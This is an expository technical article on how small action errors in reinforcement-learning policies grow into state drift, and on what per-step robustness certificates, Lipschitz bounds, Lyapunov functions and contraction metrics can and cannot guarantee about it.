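# How small action errors grow into large state drift in closed-loop reinforcement learning

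## A policy in a feedback loop, and what a per-step certificate says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. The agent might walk a simulated robot, play a video game or steer a car. Once trained, it repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. An agent that steers slightly wrong ends up in a slightly different place and has to choose its next action from there, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does just as well on the next. Depending on the system, the agent's discrepancy can die away, stay about the same size or grow exponentially. Researchers in control theory, robotics and machine learning have studied this problem, partly because a common kind of guarantee for neural networks covers single actions but not the states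 they lead to.

### The loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a *state* x(t), which for a car could be its position on the road and its heading. The agent responds with an *action* u(t), such as a steering command. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, written π. A policy may assign probabilities to several actions, but the simplest kind picks one, so that u(t) = π(x(t)). The environment then moves to its next state according to its *dynamics* f:

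x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The function f represents the physics for a robot or the rules for a game. Where chance plays a part, f gives a probability distribution over next states. Engineers call the policy a controller and the environment a plant. Sutton and Barto count even a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment. A biased compass or a bent axle is therefore a fault in the environment, and it can make a policy with no flaw of its own act wrongly.

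After each action the environment also returns a number called the *reward*, and the agent is trained to make the total reward large. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the usual finite version, in which the agent runs for T steps (the *horizon*) and its score is the expected sum of rewards, each multiplied by a power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37 and one 1,000 steps away by almost zero, so a crash late in a long run may barely change the score.

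Putting the policy into the dynamics gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). This is the *closed loop*, in which each action depends on the state that earlier actions produced. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, calls a system open loop when something breaks that cycle, as when a driver shuts their eyes and replays a memorised series of steering movements. Feedback normally helps, because a driver who can see an error can correct it, but it can also make a system unstable and let sensor noise affect the system's motion. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) stresses that whether the corrections work depends on the combination of policy and environment. A human demonstrator may hold a robot arm steady, while a network that has learned to copy the demonstrator's actions may fail to do so with the same arm.

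### A car half a degree off course

A car travels at 30 m/s along a straight road. Its policy uses only the car's heading, and turns the car back at one degree per second for every degree it points away from the road's direction. The heading sensor then develops a fault and reads half a degree too far to the right. The policy turns the car left until the reading is zero, when the car actually points half a degree to the left. From then on, the policy holds the wheel straight.

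At that heading the car moves sideways at 30 × sin(0.5°), or about 0.26 m/s. It drifts 2.6 cm in a tenth of a second and about 2.6 m in ten seconds, enough to take it from the middle of a motorway lane well into the next one. With a correct reading, the policy would have turned the car right at half a degree per second, but it commands no turn. The car gets further from its intended path at every step even though this small steering error stays constant.

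The error does damage because it persists. If the sensor instead made a fresh random error every tenth of a second, typically of half a degree, errors to the left and right would largely cancel, and the car would usually be about a quarter of a metre off after ten seconds. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for a robot gripper. Until the gripper touches the object, a constant offset in the reading gives the policy exactly the inputs it would get if the object were displaced by that amount, so the arm makes a competent reach to the wrong place. Fast, independent noise can average out over successive readings. *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, tests both kinds of error on the car's commands, using independent jitter at each step and slowly wandering errors that represent wheel misalignment or a crosswind.

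What the policy can observe matters just as much. The same car could have a camera that reads its lane position correctly and a policy that treats one metre off centre like two degrees of wrong heading. The sensor fault would still shift the steering command by half a degree per second, but the car would settle 0.25 m left of centre, where the pull back towards the middle cancels the false heading. The same steering errors displace the car by 2.6 m in one loop and 0.25 m in the other, so the size of the errors alone does not determine where the car will be. A pole balanced on a cart is harder to keep on course than either car because it falls faster the further it leans, so an early error can multiply instead of merely adding up.

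### What the certificate compares

The faulty compass is an example of an *observation perturbation*, in which the policy receives a reading o(t) instead of the true state, while the environment still evolves from the true state.

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(o(t)))

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the danger with a car that trusts a wrong GPS position and hits a wall. They imagine an adversary who picks the worst reading from an allowed set B(x), usually all readings within ε of the truth, and call the resulting decision process a state-adversarial MDP. Zhang and colleagues cap the error at each step, whereas Li and colleagues cap the combined size of all the errors in a run. Over a long run, the same ε therefore permits far more total error under the per-step cap.

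The perturbation affects the world only through the action. *Action deviation* is the size of π(o(t)) − π(x(t)), the difference at one step between the action the agent takes and the action the unperturbed policy would take in the same true state. In the car, it is half a degree per second. A *per-step certificate* is a proof that, at a given state, no allowed observation error can push the action deviation above a stated amount. It covers even the allowed errors that no tester thought of.

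Where the agent has a fixed set of actions, as in a video game, the stated amount is zero, so the certificate says that π(o) = π(x) for every o in B(x), meaning the chosen action does not change. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this certificate by the largest perturbation that leaves the chosen action unchanged, and computes a certified radius for each state that is a proven lower bound on that size. Steering angles and motor torques vary continuously, and almost any change in the reading moves them a little. For these, Zhang and colleagues compute a number U(x) such that the action moves by at most U(x) for every reading in B(x). The car leaves its lane despite having a very good certificate of this kind, which guarantees that a sensor error of up to half a degree changes the steering command by at most half a degree per second, whatever the true heading.

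In both forms the same x stands on both sides of the comparison. The certificate concerns one state, seen correctly and seen wrongly. Now let two copies of the agent start together at x(0), one with clean readings and one without. The certificate bounds the gap between their first actions. One step later the clean copy is at x(1) and the perturbed copy is at some other state x′(1), where it receives a reading o′(1). The gap between their second actions splits into two parts:

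π(o′(1)) − π(x(1)) = [π(o′(1)) − π(x′(1))] + [π(x′(1)) − π(x(1))]

The first bracket is an action deviation, which a certificate computed at x′(1) would bound. Certificates along the clean copy's path do not bound it, because x′(1) is not on that path. The second bracket compares the policy's clean responses to two different true states. Per-step certificates are not meant for this comparison, and the one at x(1) covers it only while the two states are closer together than the allowed sensor error. Neither bracket accounts for how f changes the distance between the states, and f can increase that distance even when both copies take the same action.

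The same gap appears when a policy is trained to imitate an expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the policy's error at states the expert visited from its error along its own path, and the second can be exponentially larger. *DRAP* (2026) describes how a robot that has strayed receives unfamiliar observations, becomes more likely to err again, and can fail the task even though its prediction error at each step stays small.

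The one exception is a deterministic environment where a discrete certificate holds at every state of a run. The perturbed agent then takes the same first action as the clean one, so it reaches the same second state, where the next certificate applies, and it follows the original path to the end. Wu and colleagues use this reasoning to certify the return of a whole run. Zhang and colleagues certified every frame of their test games of Pong, though only for the starting positions they tested. This argument fails if any step is uncertified, and it fails for continuous actions unless U(x) is zero.

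A certificate also applies only to the policy that was certified. Many methods certify a smoothed version of the policy, which averages the network's responses over many randomly disturbed copies of the reading. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), running the smoothed policies cut the success rate to about 65% even without an attack, so the system deploys the unsmoothed network, for which the certificate does not hold.

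### Drift and harm

An agent's *nominal trajectory* is the sequence of states it would visit with no perturbation. *State drift* at a given step is the distance between the actual state and that trajectory. Goyal measures it in robot simulators by running a policy twice from the same state with the same random draws, slightly changing one action in one of the runs, and recording how far apart the runs get.

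Action deviation is the difference between two actions at the same state and moment, while state drift is the difference between the states in two histories. Harm is distinct from both. In the literature it usually means lost reward or a broken safety limit, and it depends on which states the drift leads toward.

The state can drift far without any loss of reward. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk forwards across a flat floor. According to MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Ant*, the standard task gives sideways velocity zero weight in the reward, and Gymnasium, the library that supplies the task, leaves the body's horizontal position out of the policy's observations. An Ant that ends up ten metres to the left of its nominal trajectory can therefore walk exactly as before and lose no reward for being there.

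A very small drift can make an agent fail. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for an ordinary step and 100 for a step into the cliff. The shortest route runs along the edge, so a drift of one square can bring the larger penalty. Ant has a similar limit on body height. With the default settings in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, the episode ends if the height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0.

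An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that an agent stayed near its intended path, and a bound on drift guarantees safety only if we also know where the hazards are. For this reason, Wu and colleagues define separate certificates for single actions and for cumulative reward.

Researchers study how action errors become drift, and how drift becomes harm, in several ways. Mathematicians and control theorists prove limits on drift under stated assumptions about f and π, and they also construct systems in which drift must explode. Other researchers compute certificates for particular trained networks, which may cover a single action, a whole region of states or a complete episode. Simulator experiments measure how drift grows under realistic policies, but only for the states and disturbances the experimenters tried. Attack experiments search for the observation errors that do the most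 damage, but failing to find a damaging error does not show that none exists. Trials on robots and vehicles include friction, delay and worn parts that the models leave out, but the nominal trajectory is hard to determine because nobody can rerun a physical trial exactly, with only the disturbance removed.

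## Worst-case bounds on how fast drift can grow

A per-step certificate may guarantee that observation errors never change a robot's action by more than ε. The usual way to turn that guarantee into a bound on state drift uses *Lipschitz constants*. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The functions 3x and −3x both have the constant 3, because distance has no sign. The resulting bound has a short proof, but it can be too large by many orders of magnitude for a policy that corrects its own errors.

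### The recursion

The derivation uses three constants. L_x bounds how much the next state changes per unit change in the current state when the action is fixed. L_u bounds how much the next state changes per unit change in the action when the current state is fixed. L_p bounds how much the policy's action changes per unit change in the state.

Take again two copies of the agent that start together, one following the nominal trajectory x(t) and the other taking actions u′(t) within ε of π(x′(t)). If the state drift is e(t) = ‖x′(t) − x(t)‖, one step later it is

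e(t+1) = ‖f(x′(t), u′(t)) − f(x(t), π(x(t)))‖

By the definitions of L_x and L_u,

e(t+1) ≤ L_x e(t) + L_u ‖u′(t) − π(x(t))‖

The gap between the two actions splits as before into the action deviation, which is at most ε, and the policy's clean response to a different state, which is at most L_p e(t). Therefore

e(t+1) ≤ (L_x + L_u L_p) e(t) + L_u ε

Write G for L_x + L_u L_p, the growth factor in this bound. Drift starts at zero, so e(1) is at most L_u ε, e(2) is at most (1 + G) L_u ε, and after T steps

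e(T) ≤ L_u ε (1 + G + G² + … + G^(T−1)) = L_u ε (G^T − 1) / (G − 1)

The closed formula on the right holds unless G equals 1. When G is below 1, the drift stays under L_u ε / (1 − G) however long the agent runs. When G equals 1, the bound is T L_u ε, which grows linearly with T, like the sideways drift of the car with the faulty compass. When G is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with T.

Early errors matter most in the exponential case because they have the most time to grow. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) gives the bound for two fixed sequences of actions, in which each later step multiplies an error's contribution by L_x. With L_x = 1.1 and equal errors over 50 steps, the first ten errors account for 62% of the final bound. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same sum to bound how far a long imagined run can stray from the real one,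 where ε is the learned model's one-step prediction error.

For a system that moves continuously, the dynamics give the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u). With constants for this new f, the same reasoning leads to

de/dt ≤ K e + L_u ε, where K = L_x + L_u L_p

*Grönwall's inequality*, which Thomas Hakon Grönwall first proved in 1919, turns a limit on a quantity's rate of change into a limit on the quantity itself. Here, for K above zero, it gives

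e(t) ≤ (L_u ε / K) (exp(Kt) − 1)

Lipschitz constants cannot be negative, so neither can K, and this bound never levels off, even when the true drift does. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + u pulls any two states together without help from a policy. With ε = 0.01, the true drift stays below 0.01, but the bound reaches about 220 after ten seconds.

### Feedback counted as amplification

The discrete recursion has the same problem once a policy is involved. Consider a system with a single number as its state,

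x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

and let every action be wrong by up to 0.01 for 50 steps. In the worst case all the errors point the same way. If the agent replays a recorded list of actions without looking at the state, each step multiplies the existing drift by 1.1, and the drift can reach about 11.6.

With the policy u = −0.6x, each step still multiplies the drift by 1.1 but also subtracts 0.6 times the drift, so the true growth factor is 0.5 and the drift stays below 0.02. The Lipschitz bound for this policy, with L_x = 1.1, L_u = 1 and L_p = 0.6, adds the 0.6 instead of subtracting it. Its growth factor is therefore L_x + L_u L_p = 1.7, which allows a drift of about 4.8 billion.

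| How the agent acts | True growth factor | Largest drift after 50 steps | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays recorded actions | 1.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Feedback u = −0.6x | 0.5 | under 0.02 | 4.8 billion |
| Feedback u = +0.6x | 1.7 | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion |

The policy u = +0.6x pushes the state further away whenever it strays. Its Lipschitz constant is also 0.6, and for this policy the bound is exact. A bound that depends on the policy only through L_p is the same for both policies, so it must be large enough for the one that increases drift. Stronger correction even makes the bound larger. The policy u = −1.1x removes all existing drift at every step, yet its bound uses a growth factor of 2.2.

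More generally, L_u L_p is never negative, so G can be below 1 only if L_x already is. The recursion can therefore show that a policy does not spoil dynamics that shrink differences without feedback, but it cannot show that feedback has stabilised dynamics that don't. A large Lipschitz bound is thus not evidence that drift will be large, although a small one proves that drift stays small.

The closed loop as a whole, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6x(t) = 0.5x(t), has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Adding the absolute values of 1.1 and −0.6 gives 1.7 instead, because it ignores that the two effects partly cancel. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes the same loss of information in methods that compute boxes guaranteed to contain every reachable state. The simplest such method computes the full range of the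 network's outputs and lets any output occur with any state, which in effect treats the controller as an adversary. In the system above, if x lies between −1 and 1, this method puts the next state between −1.7 and 1.7, when it must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

### A robotics argument that relies on the constant

Such a constant is only an upper bound on the growth rate, but *SegDiff* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the real rate. The paper presents a policy for robot arms that predicts the arm's whole path to the next *keypose*, a moment when the gripper opens or closes or the arm almost stops. It compares this policy with sliding-window policies, which predict a short window of actions and keep moving the window forward. The appendix derives the recursion above for sliding-window policies, with the growth factor L_x + L_u L_p, and a bound for a predicted path to a keypose, with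 the growth factor L_x alone. Since the first factor is larger, the paper concludes that errors diverge faster in the closed loop and that its method slows the divergence.

This does not follow, because a larger upper bound does not imply a larger true value. L_x + L_u L_p is larger than L_x for every policy that responds to the state at all, including one that stabilises the system perfectly. In the scalar example, the same argument would imply that replayed actions (1.1) are better than the corrective feedback (1.7), although replaying can produce almost 600 times as much drift.

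The derivation has other gaps. The robot plans each path from its actual state, but the proof assumes that every planned action stays within ε of the expert's action on the original path. The paper's initial assumption applies only when the policy and expert are in the same state. Accounting for the difference between their states would bring L_p back into the bound. The closing comparison also mixes two measures. For sliding-window policies, it sums the drift over the entire run, which gives a total proportional to T² when the growth factor is 1. For SegDiff, it takes the largest single keypose error, which is proportional to the length of one segment.

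The experiments do not support the inference either. On RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, both SegDiff and its main baseline, Diffusion Policy, ran in a closed loop, predicting again after each action. When Cao and colleagues made SegDiff follow each predicted path to its end without updating it, average success on ten tasks fell from 86% to 68%. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of learning such long predictions, and success rates do not measure drift, so this is not a clean test of how fast drift grows. SegDiff's advantage over Diffusion Policy (86.7% against 54.4%) therefore needs another explanation. It may be that keyposes physically absorb errors, as Cao and colleagues suggest and as might happen when closing fingers centre an object. Their proof assumes this effect and does not derive it.

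Running without feedback can be better in some systems. Suppose the dynamics are x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and a badly trained policy has learned u = +0.6x. Errors halve at each step if the actions are replayed, but grow by 10% if the policy responds to them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that, when the dynamics are stable by themselves, sufficiently long *action chunks* (sequences of actions that a policy emits at once and executes without looking again) can prevent exponential growth. It is less clear whether this explains the success of chunking in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that committing to a whole sequence was not necessary. Policies that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation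 several steps old, matched or beat chunked policies on average over 90 simulated tasks. The sign and size of the policy's response have to be determined for each system. Goyal found in robot simulators that replanning often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink.

### Growth that is only polynomial

Drift can be large without growing exponentially. A *double integrator* is a mass whose acceleration is the action, such as a spacecraft firing a thruster far from any planet. Let its acceleration be too high by a constant 0.01 m/s². After 100 seconds its speed is wrong by 1 m/s and its position by

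½ × 0.01 × 100² = 50 m

If the action set the speed directly, an error of 0.01 m/s would displace the mass by only 1 m in the same time. Because the action sets the acceleration, the error accumulates twice, first into speed and then into position, so drift grows with the square of time instead of linearly. As with the car, the drift also depends on whether the error persists. A new random acceleration error every tenth of a second, typically of 0.01 m/s², would leave the mass about 1.8 m off after 100 seconds.

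Polynomial drift is much easier than exponential drift to limit by improving accuracy. Doubling the run time multiplies the double integrator's drift by four at any run length. In the scalar system with replayed actions, going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the drift by about 118, to nearly 1,400. Halving the action error lets the double integrator run 41% longer before it reaches the same drift, but it gives the scalar system only about seven more steps. Improving the policy can therefore realistically keep polynomial drift within limits, but under exponential growth, longer runs soon require more accuracy than any sensor or motor has.

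The Lipschitz recursion often does not distinguish these cases. If the 100 seconds are divided into 1,000 steps, and drift is measured as the Euclidean norm of the position error in metres and the speed error in metres per second, a single step can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.051. Compounding that factor over 1,000 steps gives a bound of about 10²⁰ m, while the true drift is 50 m.

This example has no corrective feedback. The recursion overestimates the drift because it assumes that every step stretches the difference as much as any step could. A mixture of position and speed errors stretches the most, but as the speed error moves the mass, position error, which does not grow on its own, makes up more and more of the difference.

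In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict simulated linear systems one step at a time and fed each prediction back in to get the next. The error soon levelled off in stable systems but diverged too fast to plot in unstable ones. The matrices they used for the stable systems could have off-diagonal entries close to 1, large enough to stretch some differences between states by half or more in one step. For such a matrix, the recursion would give exponential growth for an error that in fact levels off.

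### Tighter bounds and their costs

One remedy is to keep the signs. According to Söderlind (2006), in *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*, the numerical analyst Germund Dahlquist introduced the *logarithmic norm* in his 1958 thesis to obtain error bounds that distinguish running a differential equation forwards from running it backwards. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax it is

μ(A) = limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1) / h as h shrinks to zero from above

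where I is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged. This is the fastest rate, relative to its current size, at which any difference can start to grow. For dx/dt = −x, the ordinary norm of A is 1 but μ(A) is −1. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) proves that differences change by a factor of at most exp(μ(A)t), and that no smaller constant would work at all times. The bound can therefore decay, whereas the one built on the ordinary norm only rises.

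For nonlinear systems the corresponding quantity is a *one-sided Lipschitz constant*, which measures how fast two states move apart along the line between them. It can be negative, and the differential form of Grönwall's inequality still holds with a negative rate. *On nonlinear difference and differential equations* reports that, for differential equations, estimates using this constant are always sharper than ordinary Lipschitz ones. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) studies how to keep a system safe when its controller has only an estimate of the state. It notes that a bound based on Lipschitz constants of the dynamics may be impractical, and instead uses a one-sided constant for the dynamics and backup controller together. A negative constant amounts to a stability condition, and there is a large theory of such conditions.

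With a closed-loop constant, the dynamics and the policy can no longer be analysed separately. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) calls this constant difficult to capture and avoids it by comparing two trajectories that receive identical inputs, so that only the open-loop constant matters. That comparison isn't possible when the perturbed agent reacts to its own state. Jafarpour and colleagues instead combine the *Jacobians* (matrices of partial derivatives) of the dynamics with linear bounds on the neural network before computing a box, which captures the policy's correction to first order. They tested the method on a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. Methods that follow the interaction more closely are often too slow for systems of that size.

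Local constants address a different source of waste. A global constant has to cover the most sensitive state anywhere, even one the agent never approaches. Goyal found that error growth varied considerably between states within a single manipulation task, so one number describes such a task poorly. Consider the closed loop

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)³ + d(t)

where d(t) is the effect of the action error and the nominal state is zero. The slope is 0.5 + 3x², which has no upper limit over all x but stays below 0.62 while x is between −0.2 and 0.2. If d(t) is at most 0.01, the recursion with 0.62 keeps the drift under 0.027. This lies inside the region where the constant holds, so the argument is complete. If d(t) can be 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.26, outside the region, and proves nothing. A local constant always requires this extra proof that the agent stays where the constant is valid.

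It is also possible to follow the nominal trajectory and multiply the closed-loop Jacobians in order. At each step that matrix is

A(t) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x)

evaluated at the nominal state. The product keeps both the sign of the policy's correction and the direction of the drift. For the double integrator without feedback, the product of all 1,000 matrices stretches a difference by a factor of about 100, while multiplying the 1,000 separate stretch factors gives about 5 × 10²¹. But a Jacobian describes only very small differences, so a rigorous bound must also limit the curvature that it leaves out. The result covers one trajectory and needs fresh derivatives at every step. If a foot or a gripper makes contact, the derivative may not exist at all.

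Finally, measuring distance differently can tighten the bound. In the double integrator, if a speed error of 1 m/s counts as much as 30 m of position error instead of 1 m, the largest possible stretch in one step falls from 1.051 to about 1.0017. The 100-second bound then falls from 10²⁰ m to about 77 m, although the true motion is unchanged. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* gives the example of a matrix under which differences eventually decay at a rate of 4.55. Measuring distance by the sum of the components proves a rate of 4.5, while using the largest component proves only 3.

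Finding a good weighting is a search problem. For a nonlinear system, the best one may change from state to state, and it can also depend on the horizon. The weight of 30 works well for 100 seconds, but for 1,000 seconds it gives a bound of about 300,000 km when the true drift is 5 km.

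## Stability conditions that keep drift bounded

Without feedback, the double integrator's drift keeps growing with time for any choice of weights in the distance. If action errors persist, drift can stay below a fixed level over any horizon only when the closed loop pulls stray states back. Control theorists have several ways to prove that it does, most of them based on a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

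### A quantity that falls at every step

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns every state a number that is zero at the state where the agent should settle and positive everywhere else. For a pendulum with friction, energy is the natural candidate because friction reduces it until the pendulum hangs still.

Suppose that V falls by a fraction a at every step when the policy acts without error, and that an action deviation of at most ε can add no more than bε to it. Then

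V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − a) V(x(t)) + bε

When V is large, the loss of aV outweighs the gain of bε. When V is small, the gain can win. The two balance at the level V* = bε/a. Subtracting V* from both sides of the inequality gives

V(x(t+1)) − V* ≤ (1 − a) (V(x(t)) − V*)

Any excess over V* therefore shrinks by a fraction a at every step, and a run that starts below V* stays below it. With a = 0.1, b = 1 and ε = 0.01, V* is 0.1. An agent that starts at V = 5 gets below 0.11 within 59 steps and stays there.

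To turn the level into a distance, we also need to know how fast V rises away from the target. If V is at least c times the distance from the target, the agent ends up within bε/(ac) of it. For the scalar system with the policy u = −0.6x, V can be |x|, so a is 0.5, b and c are 1, and the limit is 0.02. The Lipschitz recursion gave a bound of 4.8 billion for the same system. The new bound accounts for the sign of the correction because a describes the combined effect of the policy and the dynamics. For the same reason, a and b must be recomputed for every new policy, even one that closely imitates a stable expert.

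### Drift from a moving trajectory

In 1989 the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced a general version of this property, *input-to-state stability*. If we measure the state x(t) from its resting point, a system has the property when

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest input so far)

The first term depends on the starting point and decays to zero over time. The second is zero when there is no input and grows with the input's size. If a Lyapunov function satisfies the inequality above, the system has this property with the action deviation as the input.

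But a nominal trajectory usually moves, and input-to-state stability may tell us almost nothing about the drift from it. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of stability with the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁²

The terms x₁x₂ and −x₁² only turn the state around the origin, so the distance to the origin shrinks at rate 1 from every starting point. If we add a constant push of 3 to the second equation, the system can rest at the point (0, 3), where the push cancels the pull towards the origin.

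If a small error moves x₁ from zero to one millionth, x₁ grows at rate 2 near (0, 3) and is no longer small after about seven time units. The state eventually settles near (1.4, 1), about 2.4 away from where it would have stayed. An error of one billionth has the same outcome a few time units later. Input-to-state stability still holds, because both resting points lie within 3 of the origin. But it only limits the drift to 6, the greatest possible distance between two states within 3 of the origin, however small the error was.

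David Angeli, another control theorist, studied the missing property in 2002. *Incremental input-to-state stability* compares two trajectories with each other:

‖x′(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x′(0) − x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest difference between the inputs)

If the nominal copy makes no action errors, the perturbed copy makes errors of at most ε, and both start in the same state, the drift never exceeds γ(ε). We need this bound to turn a per-step certificate into a guarantee about where the agent ends up. The certificate must bound the action deviation at every state the perturbed agent can reach, and the closed loop must be incrementally stable there.

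### The size of the bound

In the most useful case, differences between runs fade exponentially. Any two error-free runs that start a distance s apart are then at most C₀ρᵏs apart after k steps, where ρ is below 1. The constant C₀ allows differences to grow for a while before they fade.

To bound the drift, take the perturbed run and imagine a series of variants in which the agent stops making errors after the first step, after the second, and so on. Two neighbouring variants differ by a single action error. That error separates them by at most L_u ε at the next step, where L_u is again the largest effect of an action on the next state. From then on both are error-free, so the separation fades. Adding up the separations between neighbours gives

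e(T) ≤ Cε (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)) < Cε / (1 − ρ)

with C = C₀L_u. The limit holds for any horizon, but it can still be large. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, it depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | Drift limit | Steps until the bound reaches half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 69 |

If the drift is a car's sideways displacement in metres, a drift of 0.4 usually leaves the car in its lane, while a drift of 2 can put it into the next one. Both loops are stable and have the same action error. The slower loop would need an action error five times smaller to reduce its drift to 0.4.

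Slow recovery also makes short tests misleading. With ρ = 0.99, the bound is only 0.79 after 50 steps, so a 50-step experiment cannot reveal a drift that later approaches 2. Small errors in estimating ρ matter too, because raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the limit.

### Contraction

Proving incremental stability directly requires comparing every pair of trajectories. *Contraction analysis*, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published in 1998, compares each trajectory only with its closest neighbours.

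Let dx/dt = f(x) now describe the whole closed loop, policy included, and let δx be a tiny displacement from a trajectory to its neighbour. The Jacobian ∂f/∂x determines how δx changes. Its squared length is δxᵀM(x)δx, where the matrix M(x), called a *contraction metric*, sets how much each kind of displacement counts. Counting 1 m/s of speed error as much as 30 m of position error was a metric of this sort, with the same weights everywhere. M(x) can also vary from state to state. The system contracts at rate α if, at every state,

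dM/dt + M(∂f/∂x) + (∂f/∂x)ᵀM ≼ −2αM

The first term accounts for how the weights change as the state moves, and the next two for how the dynamics stretch or shrink the displacement. The sign ≼ means the inequality holds for displacements in every direction. Each tiny displacement then shrinks at rate α or faster. A path between two distant states consists of many tiny displacements, so the whole path shrinks at that rate, and the states at its ends approach each other.

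The metric also gives an explicit bound on drift. Let m_min and m_max be the smallest and largest factors by which M(x) can multiply a squared length. In the theorem that Tsukamoto and colleagues prove, with L_u ε as the largest disturbance to the state's rate of change, the bound is

‖x′(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ (R₀/√m_min) exp(−αt) + (L_u ε/α) √(m_max/m_min) (1 − exp(−αt))

R₀ is the length, measured with M, of the path between the two starting states. The first term decays, and it is zero if the copies start together. The second rises to a steady level proportional to the square root of the *condition number* m_max/m_min, which measures how unevenly the metric weighs displacements. A condition number of 100 therefore makes the drift bound ten times larger than it would be for an even metric with the same rate. The version for discrete steps has the form Cε/(1 − ρ), with C = L_u√(m_max/m_min).

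The trajectories of a contracting system can grow without bound even as they converge to each other. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + eᵗ. Contraction limits drift from the nominal trajectory, but it does not guarantee that the nominal trajectory is safe.

### Training a network to satisfy the condition

For most robots, nobody can write down a suitable V or M by hand. If the dynamics are polynomials, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can search for one, but the problem quickly becomes too large to solve as state variables are added. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to represent the certificate, often training the controller at the same time.

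In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) trained one network as a controller and another as its metric. They sampled 130,000 combinations of an actual state, a planned state and a planned action, and penalised the networks wherever the contraction condition failed. They tested the method on nine simulated systems, including drones with up to ten state variables. On a nine-variable quadrotor, the controller tracked its plan with about half the error of a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

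A low training loss only means that the condition holds at most of the sampled points, but the drift bound requires it to hold wherever the trajectories go. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that exact solvers could not handle networks of the size they used. They also saw simulated runs converge even when the condition did not hold everywhere, so the controllers may perform better than the certificates guarantee.

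*Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2024) added resistance to disturbances as a direct training aim by minimising the *gain*, the largest ratio of deviation to disturbance. The user can choose which deviations count, so training for a drone among obstacles can concentrate on position, which matters more there than tilt. On a ten-variable quadrotor, this reduced the average position error from 0.051 to 0.032 compared with the method of Sun and colleagues. The largest system was a simulated rope with 22 state variables. However, Sharma and colleagues also checked the conditions at sampled points, and reported violations in both training and testing. The networks therefore nearly meet the gains obtained in training, but proving that those gains hold would need a further step.

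### Checking every state in a region

A grid can extend a check at sampled points to a whole region. Suppose a quantity must be negative throughout the region, its Lipschitz constant is L, and every point of the region lies within τ of a grid point. If the quantity is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative everywhere in the region.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, alternates this check with training, adding to the training data the points where the check fails. The systems had no controller to learn, and most had two state variables. For a damped pendulum with angle and speed between −1 and 1, the procedure found a proven metric in 19 of 20 runs. On a polynomial test system, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with a grid of about four million points. With a neural network as the metric, it needed 64 million points and succeeded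 in 13 runs.

Preciado shows that the networks were unnecessary for the same polynomial system, because a constant metric that weighs one variable 12 times as heavily as the other proves contraction. The grid also becomes impractical in higher dimensions. Extrapolating from the two-variable results, Preciado estimates that it would need 250,000 points for two variables, 240 billion for four and 4 × 10¹⁷ for six.

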